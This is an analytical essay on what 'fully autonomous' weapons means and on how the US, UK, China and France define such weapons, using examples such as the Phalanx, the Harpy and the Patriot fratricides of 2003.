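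This adds another meaning to the list, competence at everything. The case against it is convincing, but it isn't very reassuring about weapons. Competence is hard to build, but people can give a machine freedom without it. A landmine is the extreme case, since it can hardly do anything and nobody controls it once a soldier has armed it. Much of the fear of autonomous weapons is about the top right of the table, where people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. They can do that with a machine that is nowhere near perfect self-sufficiency.

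### Whether a machine could make the judgements

Someone could accept that the phrase has a clear meaning and still doubt that anyone will build such a weapon. Ganascia and colleagues doubt it because they don't see how anyone could specify the judgements it would have to make. They have in mind a weapon that recognises complex targets in complex surroundings, and does so better than people. It would need three things:

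1. a mathematical description of the situations it might meet, the things that matter in them and the actions it could take
2. a way to recognise those situations and things from its sensor data
3. a way to check that each action respects the laws of war, by avoiding unnecessary harm, distinguishing military targets from civilians and keeping the means in proportion to the aim

They expect all of this to be difficult. There is no standard battlefield to describe, and understanding a situation often means understanding what the people in it intend. There is no obvious way to turn distinction or proportionality into measurable criteria. They also ask who would write the algorithms and how anyone would prove that they comply with the law. They conclude that these problems will delay the weapons that the 2015 open letter feared, "perhaps indefinitely". They note that the letter never mentions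 this argument, though it could have used it in its own favour.

The argument partly assumes that somebody has to write the description down, but machine learning often makes this unnecessary. No engineer has a formula for what a tank looks like from the air, but a neural network can learn from labelled pictures to find tanks. A language model can give a reasoned opinion on whether a described attack would be proportionate without being given a mathematical definition of proportionality.

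Ganascia and colleagues partly anticipated this with their doubts about training sets, which would be more convincing for judging proportionality than for recognising uniforms. If a strike on a headquarters and a strike on a lorry would each kill two civilians, the first may be lawful and the second not, because the headquarters matters more to the enemy's war effort. A picture of the scene may not show that, and experienced lawyers may disagree about how to label it. Machine learning therefore replaces the problem of writing rules with that of choosing and labelling examples. It also makes compliance harder to prove, because there are no written rules for a lawyer to inspect.

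The argument, like the doubts about the letter's timetable, concerns only lawful weapons. The Harpy selects and attacks radars without judging proportionality.

A weapon does not always have to make the legal judgement itself for an attack to be lawful, because a commander can make part of it in advance by choosing the place, time and settings. The article on The Cove gives the example of an anti-tank mine with a trigger weight that only heavy vehicles reach. Another is a sea mine that responds to the sound, magnetism and water pressure typical of one kind of ship. Neither mine can assess proportionality, so this approach depends on conditions staying roughly as the commander expected, which is more likely over an hour at sea than over a month near a town.

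The argument is strongest against a weapon that armies could send almost anywhere and trust to apply the law on its own. Such a weapon may well be very far off, but it would have to do much more than the functional definition requires.

### A scale without steps

Jeangène Vilmer also argues that autonomy is a continuum rather than three separate levels, "in", "on" and "out of the loop". Weapons can switch between modes, and the change from full human control to partial control to none is gradual. The UN's group of governmental experts made a similar point in 2018, in a passage quoted in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022). The group noted that it would be difficult to set a general threshold using technical criteria alone, because autonomy is a spectrum. There could still be a real difference between partial and full autonomy,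 even without a clear line between them.

Supervision and full autonomy can be clearly different even if no exact point separates them, just as noon is clearly day and midnight clearly night although there is no exact moment when one becomes the other. An officer who spends an hour studying each proposed target before approving it is making a real decision. If the hour is cut to ten minutes, then to a minute, then to a second, and the officer is finally sent home, no human decision remains, even though nobody can say exactly when the approval stopped being a real one.

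Human Rights Watch's definition is vague at the boundary for this reason. It includes weapons whose supervision is too limited to matter, without saying how limited that is. People will disagree about a system that gives its operator five seconds to intervene, but this vagueness doesn't affect the Harpy, whose operator has no say once it is searching. Lawmakers often have to draw a line across a continuum, as with speed limits, and the line can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

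This reply works only for one function at a time. If a drone navigates alone but waits for permission to fire, there may be no good answer to how autonomous it is as a whole. The Defense Science Board was right about that. A clear idea of the end of a scale also doesn't guarantee that anything will reach it. The board's scale runs from complete human control to high-level human supervision, so it has no place for a weapon that nobody supervises.

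### From decades ago to perhaps never

If "fully autonomous" means that nobody intervenes after activation, militaries have had such weapons for decades. According to the article on The Cove, the first in the American inventory was the Captor, an anti-submarine mine that launched a torpedo, which the US fielded in 1979. The article also counts the Harpy. Neither weapon had to be sophisticated to meet this functional definition, which researchers still use for current weapons. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (2026) adopts it and classes Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as a defensive autonomous weapon.

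Weapons that nobody can stop after launch have existed for decades. Scharre dates homing torpedoes to the Second World War, and says that many "fire and forget" missiles can't be recalled. Most of these weapons run for a short time and attack a target that a person chose, so people are rarely alarmed that they can't be stopped. It would matter more in a weapon that searched for its own targets for days.

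Nobody has built a weapon without any human contribution, and on a strict reading of "full autonomy" nobody could. Even if one machine designed another, people would have designed the first machine or one that came before it. Jeangène Vilmer is therefore less strict when he makes an exception for machines designed by machines than he is in the rest of his argument. If he accepts the exception, he has to say how much of the design a machine must do before the human contribution stops counting. Programs can now write other programs, so this question is less fanciful than it was in 2014, but answering it would tell us little about whether anyone will be watching when the weapon fires.

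Whether a machine can set its own rules depends on what counts as setting them. A neural network learns ways of sorting targets that no programmer wrote. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022) calls it a misconception to describe such a system as making its own rules, because people specify the learning algorithm, the training data and the task. This is a fair point about who sets the task, but the same passage's claim that people have "complete supervision" of the process is too strong, because someone can choose every picture in a training set and still be surprised by what the network has learned from them.

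Philosophers usually mean something more demanding. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, notes that in robotics an autonomous machine acts without human guidance but pursues a fixed goal. In philosophy, autonomy is the capacity to "give oneself the law", which includes deciding one's own goals. *Integrations between Autonomous Systems and Modern Computing Techniques* (2019), a review of engineering research, says that a human must still assign the mission to even a fully autonomous system, but Totschnig would not call a system fully autonomous if it could only pursue the goal it was given.

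According to Totschnig, most writers on the long-term future of AI think that a machine would not rationally change its final goal. A machine whose only final goal is to protect a ship, for example, would judge any change of goal by whether it helps to protect the ship, and giving up that goal would not help. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He concludes that nobody can rule out a fully autonomous AI, but he doesn't claim that anyone can build one today. In a commentary, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis summarises his view that values would let a machine interpret and choose its goals. She adds that it is unclear how to express such values in a program.

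This meaning is the furthest from existing weapons. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, connects it with the fear of a superintelligence whose "self-generated goals" conflict with ours. Jeangène Vilmer also separates it from the autonomy of weapons, which he says is functional and not an autonomy of the will. He says that making totally autonomous weapons is in nobody's interest. It is hard to see why an army would order a weapon that might choose a different war aim, so engineers may never build one on purpose, even if it is possible. Whether machines might break their limits without anyone intending it is a separate question.

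### An argument that changes meaning halfway

Because the answers are so far apart, an argument can go wrong by using the phrase in two senses. Jeangène Vilmer's criticism of campaigners seems to do this. He says that full autonomy doesn't exist, and that campaigners are using it to frighten the public. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly:

1. A weapon is fully autonomous only if people had no part in it at any stage.
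2. People design, program and deploy every weapon.
3. So no fully autonomous weapon exists.
4. Campaigners warn the public about fully autonomous weapons.
5. So campaigners are warning the public about something that doesn't exist.

Each of the first four steps can sound true when read alone, but the conclusion doesn't follow if "fully autonomous" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means that people had no part at any stage, step 4 is false, because Human Rights Watch's definition is about selecting targets and using force, and its report wasn't a warning about weapons without designers. If it means that nobody intervenes after activation, step 1 is false, and so is step 3, because the Harpy exists. The argument seems to work only because the meaning changes between steps 3 and 4.

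Jeangène Vilmer could have avoided the mistake, because just before he calls full autonomy a false problem, he quotes the functional definition and says that Human Rights Watch uses it. He also has a separate reason for saying that autonomous weapons don't exist: he considers weapons like the Phalanx merely automatic. That claim depends on how sophisticated a weapon must be to count as autonomous, not on the role of its designers.

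The article on The Cove also uses two meanings of full autonomy, though it does so openly. It says that no weapon is out of the loop, because people design and position them all, and then says that fully autonomous weapons have been in American service since 1979. Both statements can be true. But the design and positioning happen before launch, so they can't reassure anyone worried about what happens afterwards.

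Campaigners have caused some of the confusion. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a web page introducing the Human Rights Watch paper, says that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist" but would "select and engage targets without human intervention". The Harpy was already doing that. The campaign presumably meant something more capable, perhaps a weapon that hunts people on a crowded battlefield. If so, its definition should have specified the type of target or the surroundings.

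## How governments have defined autonomous weapons out of existence

Several governments also say that fully autonomous weapons do not exist, and they make this true by defining them much more narrowly than Stop Killer Robots did. They promise not to build autonomous weapons, but they use the word "autonomous" only for a machine that nobody has, so the promise does not restrict any weapon already in use.

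A promise like this doesn't affect the weapons an army is actually buying, even though it sounds like a limit on what the army can buy. Critics who object to speculation blame campaigners for bringing science fiction into the debate, but defence ministries wrote some of it into official doctrine.

### Britain

The UK government (2011) distinguished automated from autonomous systems in a note on unmanned aircraft. An *automated* system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An *autonomous* system must be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It works out how to "bring about a desired state" from its instructions and what it perceives around it. It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still oversee it.

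This definition concerns the machine's sophistication, not who controls it, so a drone that nobody watched could be merely automated.

The note added that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would understand a situation as well as a person does. It said nobody could build such a system yet, so no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous. It also said manufacturers would probably sell systems with very complex rules as "autonomous", and that officers should call these automated unless they had human levels of understanding. Drone Wars UK (2011), a group that monitors military drones, pointed out that April that many scientists used the word quite differently. The ministry didn't always follow its own rule. As Jeangène Vilmer noted, it presented its experimental drone Taranis as fully autonomous.

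In its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, the UK government repeated the definition and added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It said such weapons did not exist and probably would not "for many years, if at all".

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI criticised the UK government's definition of autonomous weapons as "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The committee thought the definition limited Britain's part in the international debate and made an agreed definition harder to reach. It warned that without agreed definitions the country could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to produce a new definition within eight months, the same as or similar to those used by the rest of the world. The government reprinted the relevant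 passages in its reply that June.

The ministry replied that it had "no plans to change the definition", and fairly pointed out that the UN's group of experts had not agreed on one. But most of the definitions in use were functional, unlike Britain's.

The ministry loosened its position slightly in *Human-Machine Teaming*, a concept note from May 2018, which kept the official definition but accepted that people use "autonomy" in three senses. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, describes them. In technical discussions, even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous. In ethics and law, the word implies agency, which no machine has. The word can also describe how far a machine can do a particular task by itself, and the ministry's staff found this third sense more useful. Article 36 welcomed it as a way to move away from the official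 definition.

The ministry later withdrew the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with a general publication on air power, according to the web page for the UK government's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*. In December 2023 a second Lords committee proposed defining "fully" autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without "further intervention by an operator". This is close to the American definition. The committee proposed defining "partially" autonomous weapons as those with varying degrees of autonomy in these critical functions.

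*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) said the UK government did not intend to adopt any official definition "at this time", partly because campaigners might use one as the starting point for a treaty. Ministers did not defend the wording of the old definition, which the ministry had kept in 2018 because no international one existed.

Peers debated the refusal that April. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), one complained that they had to guess at the government's approach through "a series of inferential leaps". The speaker said peers understood that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous", but that words in it such as "desired", "goals" and "unpredictable" were unclear too.

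Britain also uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which already exist. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the idea could gain support abroad, but that nobody had yet worked out what it meant.

Britain gave up the old definition just as machines were coming closer to meeting it. In 2011, no machine could take a general instruction and work out how to carry it out. Today's language models can take a goal written in ordinary English, choose between several plans and act on one. Whether they "understand" the goal is debatable, and few people would call them self-aware. But if a ministry still used the first sentence of the definition and put such a model in charge of a group of drones, it would have to explain why the system was not autonomous.

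### China

China's definition has more parts. It first listed five characteristics in 2018, and restated them in August 2022 as the marks of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), they are:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon has a sufficient lethal charge and the means to deliver it.
2. **Autonomy.** There is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
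3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China proposes a ban only on weapons with all five characteristics, so a weapon that kills, runs without supervision and can't be stopped would still fall outside the ban if it didn't learn. If lethality and any one of the others were enough, the ban would cover many weapons in service, including any explosive torpedo that its crew can't call back. The list is also "not limited to" these five, so another government could argue for a sixth condition, which would narrow the ban further.

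The fourth condition makes the proposed ban largely redundant. The laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a weapon that killed regardless of its target would be illegal even without a new treaty. It would also endanger the army that launched it.

China's paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them "at any time". Many weapons fail this test without coming close to the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. For example, a weapon that selects its own targets, can't be recalled and never learns fits neither category, and the paper has no third category for it.

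China had not changed its position by early 2026. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, found that it had kept its all-five threshold through the 2025 talks. His review, *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), was published that March by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. He argues that the threshold excludes a wide range of new weapons, many of which China is developing. Chinese diplomats support a binding treaty, but only "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states have agreed on definitions. In November 2025 China abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution that called for urgent work on such a treaty, which 156 states supported. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted later that month, backs the UN expert group and offers no new definition.

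### France and Japan

In an April 2019 speech entitled "Terminator ne défilera pas au 14 juillet" (Terminator won't march in the Bastille Day parade), the French government said it would not use lethal autonomous weapons, which the French call SALA. That August, at the talks in Geneva, it defined a SALA as a *fully* autonomous weapon, able to define or alter the framework of its own mission without human approval and to use lethal force without any human control or supervision.

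The armed forces minister then asked the ministry's ethics committee for advice. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) separates two kinds of weapon:

- A **SALA** is programmed so that it can change its own operating rules, particularly on engaging targets, beyond the framework set for it. It can then decide to act without a commander having assessed the situation.
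- A **SALIA** is a lethal weapon that "integrates" autonomy. After assessing the situation, a commander can hand it critical functions, including identifying and engaging targets, for a limited time, in a limited area and under set conditions. It must have safeguards that stop commanders from giving up the assessment of the situation or the reporting of what happened.

The committee wanted France to refuse to use, make or export SALA, but to allow SALIA under conditions. Under its proposal, a French weapon could choose its own target and fire without anyone approving the shot, as long as a commander had set the limits beforehand. Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon would both call such a weapon autonomous.

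The committee acknowledged that the official French definition covers only an extreme degree of autonomy, with no human control, and systems that "n'existent pas à ce jour" (do not exist today). It also reported that some experts consider a machine that changes its own programming a contradiction in terms, because people would have programmed it to do so. The committee itself wrote that humans set a machine's rules, including any that let it depart from the others.

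De Ganay and Gouttefarde, the two members of parliament who reported on these weapons in 2020, had proposed a definition closer to the functional one. They defined a SALA as a weapon that can choose and engage a target in a changing environment without human intervention, but still concluded that none existed. A Harpy selects a radar without human help, so their conclusion must depend on what counts as a "changing environment".

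The French distinction is more restrictive than the British one, because the committee put conditions on the permitted weapons. Commanders would have to approve any new framework explicitly, however urgent the situation. One SALIA could not give another a mission that went beyond its original limits. Enforcing this advice would restrict weapons that French companies can build now.

The committee also thought that someone could build a SALA in the medium term, and that terrorist groups or hostile states might want one. It admitted that a weapon exceeding its limits might occasionally bring a military advantage that a commander would accept. It therefore wanted the boundary to rest on technical or organisational safeguards, not only on commanders using the weapon properly.

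Japan's pledge is older and depends less on a hypothetical machine. At the first UN expert meeting, in May 2014, Japan said it had no plans to develop robots that could kill with the human out of the loop. That description includes robots that can't understand intent or rewrite their own rules.

### Four weapons and four definitions

The table compares the definitions by applying them to the landmine, the Phalanx, the Harpy and an attack drone that loses its radio link and carries on to a target by itself. "Caught" means the weapon counts as autonomous under the American or British definition, as "unacceptable" under the Chinese one, or as a SALA under the French committee's.

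| Weapon | US (2023) | UK (2011 and 2017) | China (2022) | French committee (2021) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmine | Not caught: excluded by name | Not caught: automated | Not caught: does not learn | Not caught: automated |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Caught, as operator-supervised | Not caught: follows preset rules | Not caught: the crew can stop it | Not caught: probably a SALIA |
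| Harpy | Caught | Not caught: follows preset rules | Not caught: attacks only radars, does not learn | Not caught: cannot change its rules |
| Drone that has lost its link | Caught only if it chose the target itself | Not caught: automated | Not caught: does not learn | Not caught: cannot change its rules |

Under the American definition, the drone is semi-autonomous, like a homing missile, if the pilot picked out a particular tank before the link failed and the drone only has to follow it. If the link failed earlier and the drone found a tank for itself, it is autonomous.

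British doctrine makes no such distinction. The 2011 note lists both automatic target recognition and a pre-programmed response to a lost link as examples of automated functions, so a drone that combined them would still count as automated. British forces were much more cautious in practice. According to the 2017 doctrine, every armed remotely piloted aircraft had an assured procedure for losing its link, and typical procedures for such aircraft were to circle, climb or fly home. But that was an operating rule, and the definition would not have stopped the ministry from buying an aircraft that attacked when it lost its link. Under the doctrine, anything built mainly to deliver a warhead and not to come back was also not an unmanned aircraft, so the Harpy would be classed as a missile.

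Of the four weapons, the landmine comes closest to what China wants to ban. It is lethal, nobody controls it once it is armed, the soldier who laid it usually can't switch it off, and it will maim whoever steps on it. It fails only the fifth condition, because it doesn't learn, so the definition would exclude it.

The French column is less certain than the others because the committee did not go through weapons one by one. It did say that a naval mine that detects a warship is merely automated, since it links one sensor to one reaction, and a landmine is simpler still. The Phalanx assesses what it detects before firing, so it looks more like a SALIA. A Harpy could be one too, if it had the safeguards the committee asked for. Without them it would fit neither category, and the committee, like China, has no name for such weapons.

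### The case for a narrow definition

These governments have reasons for wanting a narrow definition. Warships have relied on guns like the Phalanx for decades, and few people object to them. The French committee expected the need for such defences to grow as missiles exceeded five times the speed of sound and small drones attacked in swarms, too fast and too numerous for a crew to handle. China argues that autonomy at one stage of an attack doesn't necessarily make the attack indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence. The British government says that high-speed air defence or a battle at sea may justify more autonomy than fighting in a city would.

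A narrow ban may also be easier to agree on and to apply. China's model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits only one kind of laser. France wanted to avoid confusion between SALA and existing weapons that are remotely controlled, merely automated, or use AI to help a person decide.

In 2024 the British government argued that a functional definition depends on what a weapon *can* do, whatever controls its users apply. A navy might buy a gun with an automatic mode and forbid its crews to use that mode. A ban based on the definition could still cover the gun, because it can select and attack targets without further intervention, even if a sailor approves every shot. Ministers also argued that the laws of war already prohibit the outcomes that worried the peers, and that hostile states would ignore a treaty themselves while using it to hold back British research.

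These are good reasons for a narrow ban, but a state can support a narrow ban without defining autonomous weapons narrowly. The Pentagon counts the Phalanx as autonomous and still allows it. China's paper calls both its acceptable and its unacceptable weapons "autonomous", so China too could count the Phalanx as autonomous and permit it. A treaty could also regulate the gun's automatic mode without restricting the gun itself. The protocol on blinding lasers constrained states because it covers weapons that engineers knew how to build.

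Earl Attlee, a Conservative who supported the government in the House of Lords debate, gave another reason to leave the term undefined. He said a definition might exclude developments that nobody had anticipated. His argument gives some support to a government that has no definition, but it counts against governments whose definitions are so demanding that they exclude almost everything.

### What the critics feared

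In 2014, when the UN talks had barely begun, Nicholas Marsh, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, warned that states would set the threshold for autonomy too high for a ban to matter.

Article 36 made the same complaint about Britain. Its *Lords AI committee*, posted in the week of the 2018 report, placed the British definition "in the realm of science fiction" and borrowed the phrase "unicorns on rainbows" to describe its threshold for autonomy. The group feared that Britain might acquire weapons that chose and attacked targets without acceptable human control, and not have to call them autonomous. The peers had written of an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". That July, Article 36 added that a promise not to develop autonomous weapons as Britain defined them "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint".

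Neither piece names a British weapon that fell outside the definition in this way, so they show that the definition left a loophole, not that anyone had used it. The criticism of the promise is harder to answer, because the ministry had said that the weapons it was renouncing might never exist.

In July 2018, however, Article 36 advised Britain against rushing out a new definition, because it thought other governments were too divided for one to help. It wanted Britain to explain what control people must keep over choosing and attacking targets, at particular places and times. The government's 2024 position also puts human control ahead of definitions, but it spreads that control over a weapon's whole "lifecycle", from design to the review after an attack. This could include good safeguards, but it also allows an engineer's work to count as human involvement in an attack that nobody supervised.

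Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) was scornful of the 2024 refusal. Ministers had said the push to turn definitions into bans threatened defence at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. To Drone Wars UK, this seemed to mean that adopting a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russia, and it replied, "Really?" The mockery is a little unfair, since the ministers were worried about a treaty that might follow from the definition. But they could have opposed a treaty in other ways, as the United States has.

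The American definition covers more weapons than the other three in the table, but the United States still resists binding rules. It and Russia both voted against the 2025 General Assembly resolution. In November 2026 the two countries prevented the CCW from opening treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States instead gave their experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the text during the last night of the talks. China, which has the narrowest definition of the four, says it wants a binding treaty once states have agreed on what to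 ban.

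## The case that weapons already in use are being neglected

In 2018 Ingvild Bode, who studies war and international norms at the University of Southern Denmark, watched more than 70 countries discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. She complained in The Conversation that people talk about this technology as if it belonged to the future, although most air-defence systems already have a lot of autonomy in targeting. States that own such systems keep them out of the debate by calling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy systems".

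Bode thinks armies are settling how much human control is enough simply by using the weapons they have. By the time diplomats agree on a standard, practice may already have undercut it, so studying weapons like the Phalanx later may not make up for neglecting them now.

### How practice could set the standard

Bode worked out the argument in most detail with Tom Watts, a specialist in American foreign policy. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. A norm need not be written down, and it may hold only within one group, such as air-defence officers. Bode (2025) cites an earlier article of hers that contrasts "practice-based" norms with "public-deliberative" ones, which people work out through open debate.

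For air defence, the mechanism has roughly six steps:

1. Aircraft and missiles get faster, and engineers automate a task that crews can no longer do in time.
2. Later upgrades automate further tasks. No single upgrade looks like a decision to give up control.
3. The crew's job changes from operating the weapon to watching it, and training and procedures change to match.
4. Other countries buy the weapon and adopt the same way of working.
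5. After an accident, officials blame the operator or promise a software fix, and leave the division of work between crew and machine as it was.
6. Negotiators who need an example of acceptable control point to the weapons that everyone already has.

A British example shows how loosely human authorisation can be defined. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering a question to the defence ministry, said that a human authorises every release of weapons in British operations, even with the Phalanx gun. Watts later told a Lords committee, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, that the gun in automatic mode can engage missiles "without immediate human supervision". Both statements can be true only if switching on the automatic mode counts as authorising every shot that follows, which is a much weaker kind of authorisation than most listeners would have imagined.

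Better evidence comes from an American law that since 1987 has barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has ever defined an affirmative human decision. John Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, thinks the law has had little effect. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that the army can satisfy the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the controls. Legislators did deliberate and pass a rule in this case, but the people who built and ran the weapons decided what it meant.

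The evidence for the sixth step is thinner. Bode and Watts point to a 2020 paper in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, wrote that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Its reasons were that these systems work within tight limits, they shoot at munitions, and a person can override them. But the campaign may have accepted the systems for tactical reasons, or because its stated reasons are good, rather than because decades of use had lowered its expectations. Bode and Watts write only that existing systems have "arguably" shaped the accepted role of the operator.

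### How many such weapons there are

The fullest public count comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, collected 381 military systems from 12 countries, some in service and some still in development. They recorded which functions each one could carry out by itself. In 154 of them, autonomy helped with targeting:

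| Role of autonomy in targeting | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Can engage targets without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Advises an operator, who decides whether to engage | 50 |
| Advises an operator, but may also be able to engage alone | 31 |
| Finds targets for others to attack (almost all unarmed) | 24 |

Boulanin and Verbruggen found autonomous functions in 56 air-defence systems, 26 loitering munitions, 17 systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets, and 3 robotic sentry guns. The total is higher than 49 because it includes many systems that wait for a person's approval. At least 89 countries owned automatic air defences, and 63 of those had more than one type. Scharre and Horowitz counted far fewer than 89 countries, about 30, probably because SIPRI's total includes some defences that need a person's approval for each shot.

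The SIPRI figures count types of weapon, so a prototype counts as much as the Phalanx, even though the manufacturer had built more than 850 Phalanxes by 2017. The dataset also relies on public sources, leaves out many countries and is now nine years old. It is a reasonable guide to which kinds of weapon had autonomy in 2017, but a poor guide to how many were in use.

Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, examined 284 weapon systems from the five largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France) and coded each for 18 capabilities, from homing and navigation to identifying targets and learning. She defined autonomy as the ability to do a particular task alone, so even an ordinary homing missile has some. Her total therefore shows how far automation has spread through arsenals, but it is not a count of autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts report that the dataset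 has since disappeared from the university's website.

In a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, Roff also predicted that designers would make future weapons wait for human approval, and that commanders would then find approval too slow. This is the first step of Bode's mechanism, applied to weapons that search for targets on the ground.

The two surveys make it hard to claim that weapons which choose their own targets belong to the future. Diplomats neglected these weapons far more than researchers did. Human Rights Watch discussed the Phalanx and Iron Dome in 2012, and the foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for SIPRI's study. But the UN's disarmament research institute wrote in 2017 that the international discussion had not been about such long-deployed weapons. SIPRI urged delegates to turn away from "full"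 autonomy, ask how autonomy changes human control and work from case studies of real weapons.

### What these weapons shoot at

A diplomat might reply that there is little to discuss about the systems already in use. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, most of the 49 systems protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Crews supervise them and use the autonomous mode only when an attack would be too fast for people to respond to. The recognition software is based on principles from the 1970s and usually handles only large military objects, such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars.

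Robotic sentry guns were the only type of weapon in SIPRI's survey that used software to detect people. They couldn't distinguish a soldier from a civilian, although one model, the now-retired SGR-A1, could recognise raised arms as surrender. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets on their own.

All this makes a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea much less worrying than a drone that hunts people in a town, and it explains why hardly anyone wants to ban the Phalanx. But it describes what the designers intend a weapon to hit. The computer classifies an object as a missile from its speed, course and a few other clues in the radar data, and an aircraft with people in it can produce the same clues.

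### The Patriot in 2003

The US Army first fielded the Patriot in January 1984. In its automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for this mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile, and the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

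That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to direct each step of intercepting them, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. According to official statistics, the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later found that it had downed fewer than 9 per cent. The army nevertheless came to trust the automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley says he warned colleagues in 1992 that this would lead to trouble, and made the argument in a paper he did not publish at the time.

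On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent a friend-or-foe signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen on the jet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the symbol was wrong. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the army trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

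According to the ministry, the crew, not the machine, launched the missile. They had a minute to decide, which is long by the standards of air defence, but their approval added little information because they had almost nothing to check the computer's answer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached headquarters only through another battery's radio.

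Other causes had nothing to do with autonomy. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had failed without the crew knowing, and a reply from it would have prevented the attack. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler friend-or-foe check. The ministry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but by this it means the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

The second shootdown is closer to what people fear from autonomous weapons. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles,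 and the first available launcher fired. It destroyed an American F-18 and killed its pilot.

According to Hawley, the officer either did not know what his order would set off or forgot under pressure. An army board recommended a reprimand because he had failed to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. If Hawley's account is right, nobody decided to attack, and an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire because of the safeguard meant to restore human judgement.

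These two attacks were 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. That share is alarming, but 11 is a small number, and it leaves out all the friendly aircraft that flew past Patriots safely. Hawley's warning is stronger evidence than the percentage because he made it long before the accidents, though it rests on his own recollection.

### An airliner the computer had right

The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried the Aegis air-defence system and was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, although the Aegis displays correctly showed that it was climbing.

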